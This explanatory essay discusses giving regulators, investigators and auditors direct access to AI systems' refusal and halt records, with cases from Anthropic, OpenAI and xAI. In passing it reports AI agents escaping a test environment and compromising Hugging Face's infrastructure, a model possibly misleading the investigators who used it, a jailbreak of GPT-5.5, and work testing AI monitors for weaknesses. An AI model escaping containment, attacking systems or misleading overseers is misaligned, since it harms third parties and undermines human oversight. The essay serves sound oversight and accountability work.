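# Direct access by oversight bodies to records of refused and halted AI actions

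## How AI systems refuse or halt, and who keeps the record

AI systems refuse requests and halt actions many times a day. A chatbot declines to give instructions for making a toxin. An image generator returns a notice instead of a picture. A coding agent, an AI system that does programming tasks by running commands, is about to delete a folder when its user stops it. The company that runs the system may record each of these events, but outsiders can usually read the records only if the company hands them over. Direct access is the proposal that regulators, accident investigators and independent auditors should be able to read them without going through the company. Few people have written about the proposal under that name, and most of the relevant work concerns AI logs in general or record-keeping in other regulated industries.

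A *refusal event* is one occasion when an AI system, or a control around it, declines a request or blocks or stops an action. If the action was already under way, the refusal event is also a *halt*. A *refusal record* is the stored entry that shows which component acted, what it refused or halted, when, and why. Refusal events often leave no refusal record.

Several companies can be involved in a single refusal. The *provider* develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The *deployer* uses that model or system in its own work or service, as a bank does when it builds a customer assistant on another company's model. The *system owner* is the provider or deployer that controls the system and its logs. An *oversight body* is a regulator, an accident investigator or an independent auditor with a mandate to check the system owner.

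### Where a refusal can arise

In the simplest kind of refusal, the model replies to the customer that it cannot help. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of technical documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, this kind of refusal arrives as ordinary text, without the flag that marks other refusals. The provider has the text if it keeps conversations, and the deployer has it if it stores the replies, but neither has a proper refusal record until someone identifies the refusals in the text.

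Outside researchers identify refusals with lists of phrases. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on computer-security tasks, treats a turn as a refusal if it calls no tool and its text matches a listed phrase of apology, inability or policy, or if the provider returns its own content-filter signal. The study describes its text detector as a heuristic. It counts refusals only among failed attempts on one of its two benchmarks, but on the other it flags a matching turn anywhere in the transcript, so an agent can refuse, try again and still score points.

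A written refusal is also weak evidence of what the agent did. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that agents cause, compares the state of the system before and after the run. It counts the run as damage if there was an unauthorised change, even if the agent declared a refusal.

A refusal can also come from a *classifier*, a separate program that screens requests or outputs for certain kinds of content. When one of Anthropic's classifiers intervenes, the customer's software receives a response flagged as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five policy categories that can accompany the flag, including cyber harm, biological harm and help with developing competing AI models. The response also has a field for a short explanation, but both the category and explanation fields are empty when the refusal fits no named category. The classifier can act before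 the answer begins or partway through it, and in the second case the refusal is a halt.

This trace is more useful than a sentence of apology, but a deployer can easily miss it. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. Batch jobs also mark refused requests as succeeded. A request that fails Anthropic's input checks does return an error code, but that makes it look like a technical fault.

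A deployer can have a second model take over when a classifier blocks a request. The response then includes a marker naming both models and a list of every attempt. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns in the conversation directly to the second model. Those turns name the model that answered but carry no refusal marker, because no model declined them. One classifier decision can therefore determine which model answers the rest of a conversation, while the log shows only one refusal.

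People who use Claude directly see a notice when the model changes. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic made such notices visible for its Fable 5 model after an apology. The user may not have caused the change. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and material from connected services, so content the user never typed can trigger a block.

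A third kind of refusal, the permission check, applies to agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program holding the email account sends it, so the program is a natural place to block it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can log each such permission decision. Anthropic says the entry gives the name of the tool, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, which may be a configuration setting, a script or the user. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar entry in OpenAI's agent Codex for approved, denied and aborted actions.

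These entries belong to the deployer, if they exist. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that an organisation has to switch this logging on and choose where the data goes. By default, the log leaves out the user's prompt and the details of the tool call, so it can show that someone rejected a command without showing what the command was. Anthropic separately collects its own operational data.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that agents pause of their own accord. The pause would block the next tool call when a required input is missing, when the agent cannot confirm the current state of things, or when nobody has authorised that particular step. Their example is a payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" without being told the amount or which Sarah. The pause would leave a structured record of the missing condition and of what the agent did about it.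 In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, enforcing such pauses blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. They also point out that without the pause, the agent guesses and carries on, leaving no record that anything was in doubt. A complete set of refusal records would not reveal those cases.

An account suspension blocks the user rather than a single request. Perez reports that China's 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services provide for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in one day. The suspension would normally be recorded in the provider's account administration records, not in the conversation logs. Because suspended users send no further requests that could be refused, a fall in the daily number of refusals may mean only that the provider has suspended some accounts.

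Finally, a person can stop the system. A user can press a key, which Claude Code can log as a user abort, or a company can withdraw a product. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The reasons for a decision like that may be recorded in letters and meeting notes, while the system's own logs may show only that activity suddenly stopped.

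### Why an agent's records are scattered

A chatbot's refusals mostly happen in one place, but an agent is spread over several machines, often run by different companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could stop a running agent and a way each stop can fall short. The cloud operator in the table is a company that rents out servers.

| Site | What a halt there achieves | Where it falls short | Who typically controls it |
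|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No further output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The server that runs the program | The program shuts down | Someone can start it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
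| The servers that run the model | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | No access to the processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment loses electricity | The cut may corrupt logs, and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

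Whoever performs a halt usually has a record of it, so the table's last column is also a fair guide to where the records are, although Perez's concern is control and the table does not cover logging. None of these halts undoes a message already sent or a payment already made.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent starts to order 500 chairs instead of 50, and an employee stops it. The provider's log may contain the model's proposed order but nothing about the employee. The shop's log, if the shop switched it on, contains the abort. Only the supplier's log can show whether the order went out just before the abort. An investigator with only one of these logs would have an incomplete or incorrect account of what happened.

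In a large-scale case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of the halt, but the information needed to explain it was at OpenAI.

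Logs can be linked across such boundaries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log design in which each agent that receives a task from another agent stores a reference to the matching entry in the first agent's log. A reader who can open both logs can then follow a chain of requests from one agent to the next. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

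### What each party sees today

The provider has the widest view of what passes through its model. It can see the requests, the outputs and its own classifiers' decisions for as long as it keeps them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 requests for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to WinBuzzer. The provider does not automatically see what the deployer's program does with the output.

The deployer sees the responses it received, any refusal category they included, and the permission decisions of its own agents if it logs them. It cannot inspect the classifier to find out why a request triggered it. Perez argues that deployers depend more on the provider than airlines ever did on aircraft manufacturers, because airlines have their own engineers and flight data.

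Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The company that trained the model may still operate it and keep its logs, even though it is no longer the legal provider of that system. Because the legal provider may not hold the logs, the term "system owner" here means the company that controls them.

Oversight bodies normally see much less than either company. Perez writes that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models and that they rely on the provider's account. Regulators do have legal powers to demand logs, but those are a separate matter. Outside testing is of limited help. The testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, shows a classifier refusal with the category that the provider returns, which may be empty and is the same field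 any paying customer gets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when independent organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5, the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, and even professional testers could not readily tell which model was responding.

Public documents mostly do not show where an agent can be halted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and frameworks about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system monitors and traces the agent's actions. Only 6 clearly identified the checkpoints where a person or a rule can stop the agent, and only 1 clearly explained how anyone could challenge an action. The sample is not representative because the documents were chosen for their technical detail, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. A person affected by an agent's action,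 such as a passenger whose booking it cancelled, may not even have a reference number to quote.

### An invented image service

A hypothetical image service turns customers' typed descriptions into pictures. One company built the model and runs the service, so it is both provider and system owner, and it holds all the logs. On an ordinary day the service receives 1,000,000 requests. It answers 968,000, refuses 30,000 and fails on 2,000 because of technical faults.

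The refusals make up 3% of the day's requests. Even these totals depend on how the company classifies requests. If an input check rejects a request with an error code, the company could record it as a refusal or a fault. If a second model quietly produced a milder picture, the company could record the request as answered. In this hypothetical service, the company classifies requests correctly and uses no second model, so it has 30,000 refusal records for the 30,000 refusals.

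The company can open any of those records and see what the customer asked for, which component refused the request, and why. If a regulator receives complaints that the service blocks satirical pictures of politicians, for example, it has only those complaints and whatever the company chooses to send. Who should be able to read the 30,000 entries, and through whom should they get access?

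## How direct access differs from reporting by the owner

Suppose the regulator writes to the image service and asks why it blocks satirical pictures of politicians. Three weeks later the company sends a letter, a page of totals, and 40 of the day's 30,000 refusal records. Even if everything it sent is accurate, the regulator can't tell whether the 40 records resemble the rest, because the company picked them.

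In this arrangement, called *owner-controlled reporting*, the system owner selects the information and sends it. Its weakness is *mediation*, the owner's power to choose what an oversight body sees, when and in what form. Mediation can usefully be divided into five powers, because an owner can lose some and keep the rest.

### The powers an owner holds

The company influences what the regulator can see long before the regulator writes to it, because its engineers decide what to log. If the service stores no reason for a refusal, nobody can look the reason up later. The company can also select among existing records. Even an honest search for the word "politician" might miss every request that used a politician's name instead. The company can time its answer so that the regulator reads about blocked election cartoons after the election. It can edit or summarise the records, for example by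 replacing the customer's wording with "policy violation". It also learns from the request what the regulator is looking for. It could relax its satire rule that same afternoon, and the records from the next day onwards would look fine.

*Direct access* means that an oversight body can read the records itself, without the system owner selecting, delaying or editing them. The owner can still decide what to log and find out what interests the oversight body, unless another rule prevents it.

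Direct access lets an oversight body read only what the owner has logged. If a deployer never switches on its coding agent's permission log, for instance, the body has nothing to read. An owner that disliked direct access could comply fully and still log less. Direct access therefore needs a logging duty that specifies which refusal events the owner must record and in what detail.

An owner who knows what an auditor is checking can respond to the inquiry. The existing records will be the same even if the company's engineer sits next to her while she reads them, but the company could afterwards change the behaviour she was checking, prepare an explanation or log that subject in less detail. To avoid this, an oversight body needs confidential queries, meaning searches whose terms the owner cannot see. With 30,000 records a day, it could copy the whole day's log and search it on its own computers.

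### From published totals to a log the regulator runs

Published statistics are the most limited form of reporting. If 450 of the image service's 30,000 refusals were of political satire, the company's report that it refused 3% of requests would not reveal this. The figure would be the same if it had refused no satire and 450 more gory pictures. Incident notices contain more detail about fewer events. A rule may set the threshold and deadline for reporting, but the company usually judges whether an event crossed the threshold, and it writes the account. Incident notices are poorly suited to wrongful refusals, because a blocked cartoon hardly counts as an incident on its own, even when many are blocked.

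When an oversight body requests records, it chooses the subject and the owner runs the search. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked this way when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Some documents were unredacted, including a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, which is more than most outsiders get. But a reviewer in this position still depends on the owner to tell it which documents exist.

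An on-site inspection can be much stronger than a request for records if inspectors search the log themselves, because this removes most of the owner's power to select what they see. If they wait in a meeting room for files, the inspection is no stronger than a request, since the owner still chooses what to hand over.

A query interface on the owner's servers may likewise provide either direct access or only reporting by the owner. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends interfaces as a way to "mediate access" and so reduce the risk to trade secrets and security controls. An interface built for that purpose may return only approved fields or counts, in which case it just supplies statistics on demand. It gives direct access only if it reaches the whole log and returns each entry as stored.

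The owner could also send every entry to a third party as soon as the system creates it, as happens in some other industries. After that, the owner can't withhold or edit it. Finally, the authority could run the log itself, and the image service's software would write each refusal straight into it.

| Arrangement | Can the owner select? | Can it delay? | Can it edit? | Does it learn what the body is looking for? |
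|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes, a total is a summary | The body asks nothing |
| Incident notices | Yes, by judging what counts | Up to any deadline | Yes | The body asks nothing |
| Records on request | Yes, by running the search | Up to any deadline | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Only if its staff fetch the records | Until it admits the inspectors | Only if its staff prepare the files | Usually |
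| Query interface on its servers | Only if the interface covers part of the log | Only if it can switch the interface off | Only if the interface alters or condenses entries | Yes, unless the queries are confidential |
| Copy held by a third party | Only before sending | Only before sending | Only before sending | Only if the third party tells it |
| Log run by the authority | Only by not writing an entry | Only by writing late | Only by writing a thin or false entry | No |

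The owner decides what to log under every arrangement in the table. Even when the authority runs the log, the owner's engineers write the code that sends entries to it.

Direct access can begin with an on-site inspection, as long as the inspectors search the records themselves. But most real arrangements fall between the rows of the table, and several recent ones are hard to classify.

### The Hugging Face investigation

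After OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers worked in OpenAI's offices on unredacted material, but this arrangement fell short of direct access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in unusual detail.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

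OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded whether OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would have prevented the attack. Refusal records would be most useful for answering that kind of question.

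The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main communication channel and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected more broadly to include any contact with the communication channel during the incident. To check the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity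 on the channel, though many transcripts were missing small pieces.

A search rule narrowed the early set, so it was selective even though nobody was hiding anything. The investigators got the later set because OpenAI agreed to provide it, and they could measure its coverage because they had a separate source to compare it with.

The data and the tools for reading it also limited the investigation. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct those within the available time and computing budget. The investigators had to estimate them and checked their estimates against exact times for 20 actions. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI's cyber classifiers obstructed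 this work until OpenAI let the team use the model without them. The investigators caught a number of errors in the model's analysis, expected that there were others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. An owner can evidently still affect what investigators understand from its records after handing them over.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the investigators' description of the scope and terms of their work. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the public report paraphrases some of the rest. According to the statement on the report's first page, OpenAI made no other redactions that were important to the conclusions, except where the text notes them.

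Control over publication is separate from mediation, which affects what the oversight body can see. A regulator that can read all the records but publish none of them can still issue an order or a fine. METR has no such powers, so a limit on what it can publish is nearly as serious as a limit on what it can read.

Although the investigators spent time in OpenAI's building, they got records by request. OpenAI ran the searches, chose when the visits took place and knew every question in advance. It seems to have been generous, and Wijk and colleagues praise it for sharing more data than it had first planned. But another owner could have stopped at 285 transcripts under the same terms.

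### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". If outside evaluators could search the logs as freely as the company's engineers, they would have direct access, at least during the posting.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to direct access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio,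 a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a single chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The record of a refused request normally contains or describes something a customer typed. If Anthropic applies the customer data exclusion to those records, METR's staff might be able to study refusals and halts among Anthropic's internal agents but not the refusals the public encounters.

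OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably, and thezvi quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It may sample the model's attempts at tasks and the records of the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour, and it sets its own priorities within the run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, behaviours that monitors flagged and records of interventions in training. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

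Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most open description of the limits on access. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing some of the company's alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

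Critics have focused on access to employees and internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, grounds that seem broad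 enough to cover almost any sensitive record.

METR's assignment is the hardest to classify. METR chooses what to examine within the training run, so it has direct access to the monitoring records if it receives them whole. But OpenAI agreed to one run rather than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed. The selection therefore applies to which set of records METR can examine, not to individual records. Such a limit is harmless if a regulator sets it, or if whoever sets it doesn't yet know what the records on either side contain, but an owner that knows its own logs and sets the limit itself is still selecting what the overseer sees.

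By late November the new arrangements had produced little that outsiders could judge. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for weaknesses. This work was substantial, but METR had done the same kinds of work before the September promises, including a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring that it reported in March, so it doesn't show how much employee-level access adds. OpenAI and METR had still not settled the scope of a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, and Transluce's staff had not yet arrived.

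Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. ARC, the research centre from which METR later separated, had already suggested the New York Federal Reserve's teams inside banks as a model for AI, in a comment that NTIA cited. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them.

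### An auditor whom the owner pays

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

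Whether an overseer has direct access is separate from whether the owner pays it. Suppose the image service hires an audit firm, pays it well and lets it search the full log whenever it likes. The firm has direct access and the records it reads are complete, but its fee gives it a reason to be lenient about what it finds. Transluce, by contrast, takes no money from OpenAI but sees only what OpenAI agrees to show it.

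If a company can dismiss its auditor after a hostile report and hire another, it chooses who reads the records even if it never interferes with them. Such an auditor may not qualify as an oversight body, because an oversight body needs a mandate to check the owner and this auditor's mandate lasts only as long as its contract. Rules about who appoints the auditor, who may dismiss it and what other business it may do with the owner would solve most of this problem, but giving the auditor access to more of the log would not.

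If an audit firm reads the log and the regulator reads the firm's report, only the firm has direct access. The regulator still relies on an intermediary, but this may be a large improvement over relying on the owner if the firm is independent and sends its report straight to the regulator. If the report passes through the owner's lawyers first, the owner again controls the reporting.

### An interface the owner can switch off

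Suppose the image service gives the regulator an interface that searches the whole log and returns every record as stored. The regulator uses it daily for eleven months. Then, in the week of a scandal, the company closes the interface for maintenance.

The regulator could read everything on each of those earlier days, but the company had the power over timing all along and hadn't used it. An interface that the owner can close at will therefore provides access only as long as the owner allows it, which falls short of the definition. An interface can meet the definition even if it sometimes fails. If it is down for six hours and the service refuses requests at an even rate, the regulator can't read about 7,500 records during the outage. This matters little if it can read all of them the next morning, but it matters a lot if the company decides when the interface comes back or if the records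 from those hours are missing. A copy with a third party limits the damage because the owner can stop sending new records but can't take back the old ones.

An owner who can withdraw access can also influence a reader without doing anything. Wijk and colleagues wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation they were aware they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The same concern would probably affect anyone whose next investigation depends on an invitation. Perez proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators should have enforceable access to the evidence behind a decision to stop an AI system. Enforceable access requires a statutory power or a contract that the owner can't simply end.

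### Access to records and access to models

When companies and governments discuss "access", they often mean permission to run a model and see what it does. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but a spokesperson said those talks were not yet at a stage where he could speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the episode as a sign of how much EU regulators depend on companies volunteering. The Decoder also wrote that OpenAI's offer would let regulators monitor the model's deployment. Regulators could test the model that way, but to follow its deployment in full they would also need records of what other people had asked it and what it had refused.

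With access to the image service's model, the regulator can enter 200 satirical requests and count the refusals. This is a good experiment, and the company can't select the results, but it tests only today's version with the regulator's own wording. Only records can show whether the service blocked cartoons during last spring's election, whether the company changed a setting the day after the first complaint, or whether an employee halted a job by hand.

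Records contain only the requests that people happened to make, so they can't show how the service would treat a request that nobody has tried. Refusal records also leave out the requests that the service should have refused but answered. To find those, the regulator needs access to the model or to the records of answered requests.

An owner can also mediate access to a model by choosing which version to supply. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the fix. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree"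 version. If that version lacks the usual safeguards, as its name suggests, it would help METR measure what the model can do but would be of little use for studying what the released product refuses. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account before publication.

A serious investigation usually needs access to both the records and the models. METR's list, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, includes complete transcripts or the environments in which the incident took place, interviews with staff, searches of training data and the ability to run every model involved. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood got transcripts but could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI offered the Commission a model to run, but not the history of what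 that model had refused.

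## The argument for direct access and the objections to each premise

The argument for letting an oversight body read refusal records without going through the system owner has four premises:

1. Refusal records tell an oversight body something it needs to know, such as whether a safeguard that a company promised is working, or whether the system blocks lawful requests.
2. The system owner has the means and a motive to shape the account that the oversight body receives.
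3. Weaker remedies, such as outside testing or compulsory requests for information, leave a gap.
4. Closing that gap is worth the cost.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For instance, a regulator would have no reason to read the records if they contained nothing useful, or if the threat of a fine already made companies report everything. Because AI companies rarely publish their refusal records, most of the evidence comes from related subjects, including a robotaxi crash and the removal of posts from social networks.

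### What refusal records can tell an overseer

In January 2026, regulators in several countries wanted to know whether the safeguards on Grok worked. Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it is available on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X had launched an image feature that altered photographs of real people in response to a few words. Users soon began using it to remove the clothes from photographs of strangers, including children.

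The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over about eleven days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) separately estimated 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women and called its estimate conservative.

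Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that the figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample. Each stands for 230 images, which gives 23,230. With so few images in the sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000, which is still very large, to 28,000. The CCDH's judgments about age and about what counts as sexualised add more uncertainty.

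The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the material and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages.

xAI called the episode "isolated" and said it was fixing "lapses in safeguards", as Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) recounts. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors from Grok, and Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* reported his claim that its programming makes it refuse illegal requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as writing that "it will refuse to produce anything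 illegal".

The same day, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to paying users too, according to DW. X also said it now blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal.

Musk's claim is about refusals, so to check it a regulator would want to know whether Grok had a working filter on 29 December, how many requests the filter stopped, and what changed on 14 January. None of this can be learned from the CCDH's sample, which contains only images and therefore only requests that succeeded. Grok might have refused nine requests for each one it granted, or it might have refused none.

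Not all 3 million images count against Musk's claim, because many may have been lawful. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, explained on 3 February that sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already an offence, but that creating or requesting one would become an offence only on 6 February. If refusal records gave the reason for each refusal, they could show which rule the filter was applying and when that rule changed.

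Regulators had to start by asking X for an explanation. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January, gave it four days to respond and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) could report only that X "has said it has implemented measures", and Ofcom was still trying to find out what had gone wrong. It then sent X legally binding requests for information.

Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, or if the chatbot searched the internet to make them. Direct access to records of refusals would not have helped here, because Ofcom had no jurisdiction over the images.

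The inquiries have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding against X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate inquiry on 26 January. That inquiry covers, among other things, whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the service. It had produced no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in October that its own Grok investigation was ongoing.

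The Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The order may expire before the inquiry ends unless the Commission extends it.

A serious objection to using refusal records is that they record the occasions when a safeguard worked. The people in Grok's pictures were harmed because Grok answered, so a regulator looking for harm should apparently read the answered requests, not the refused ones.

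But the regulator needs to know about both the harmful outputs and the refusals to judge a safeguard. Suppose journalists find 1,000 harmful pictures from the invented image service. If the service refused 99,000 similar requests over the same period, its filter caught 99% of them. If it refused 1,000, the filter caught half. If it refused none, the filter was probably switched off or never existed. These percentages assume that the journalists found every harmful picture. A single user can also add fifty refusals by trying the same request fifty times, so an investigator would have to count users as well as entries.

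Daily counts would be useful too. If Grok's refusals of undressing requests had jumped from almost none to thousands on 14 January, this would support X's statement that it had introduced a new measure, and suggest that Grok had very little protection before then. The objection is still right about priorities, because a regulator that could read only one set of records should usually choose the answered requests.

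Collections of AI incidents can't supply the missing count of refusals. Perez took 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, and had two language models from rival companies independently record what, if anything, had stopped the AI system in each. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

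Harm that a refusal prevented rarely makes the news, so the figure doesn't show that safeguards fail four times out of five. Suppose AI systems attempt 1,000 harmful actions and safeguards stop 960 of them. If the database records all 40 failures but only 10 of the stops, 80% of its 50 incidents will lack a stop, even though safeguards failed in only 4% of attempts. Perez also warns that a stop that quietly averts harm is less likely to enter the database.

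The coding is also uncertain. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and Perez resolved the rest. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases in which the models' answers matched, and changed 5. The coding counts a system as not stopped if its owner withdrew it after the harm was complete. The 80% figure still has some value, but it describes only the incidents that people report. Only records of refusals and halts could show how often safeguards prevent an incident.

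Refusal records are also the main evidence of the opposite failure, when a system blocks lawful requests. When the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it cited a method of getting around the model's safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method, and the model was available worldwide again on 1 July. A company under that sort of pressure has good reason to block too much. Officials could test whether the method still worked, but they could not easily test whether the new classifier also blocked lawful requests from chemistry students or hospital pharmacists.

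People can complain about a wrongful refusal, but a chemistry student who gets an apology from a chatbot can't tell whether she triggered a filter, phrased her question badly or ran into a rule that applies to everyone. She also has no way to find other students who were refused for the same reason. An oversight body could find them if it could search the records by date and reason for refusal.

### Whether owners shape the account

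An owner can shape what a regulator learns about refusals because it decides what to log and, under most arrangements, what to send and when. Its motive depends on the criticism it faces. A company that has just produced many harmful images wants to report many refusals, while a company whose customers accuse it of censorship wants to report few. Both can often choose a true figure that suits them.

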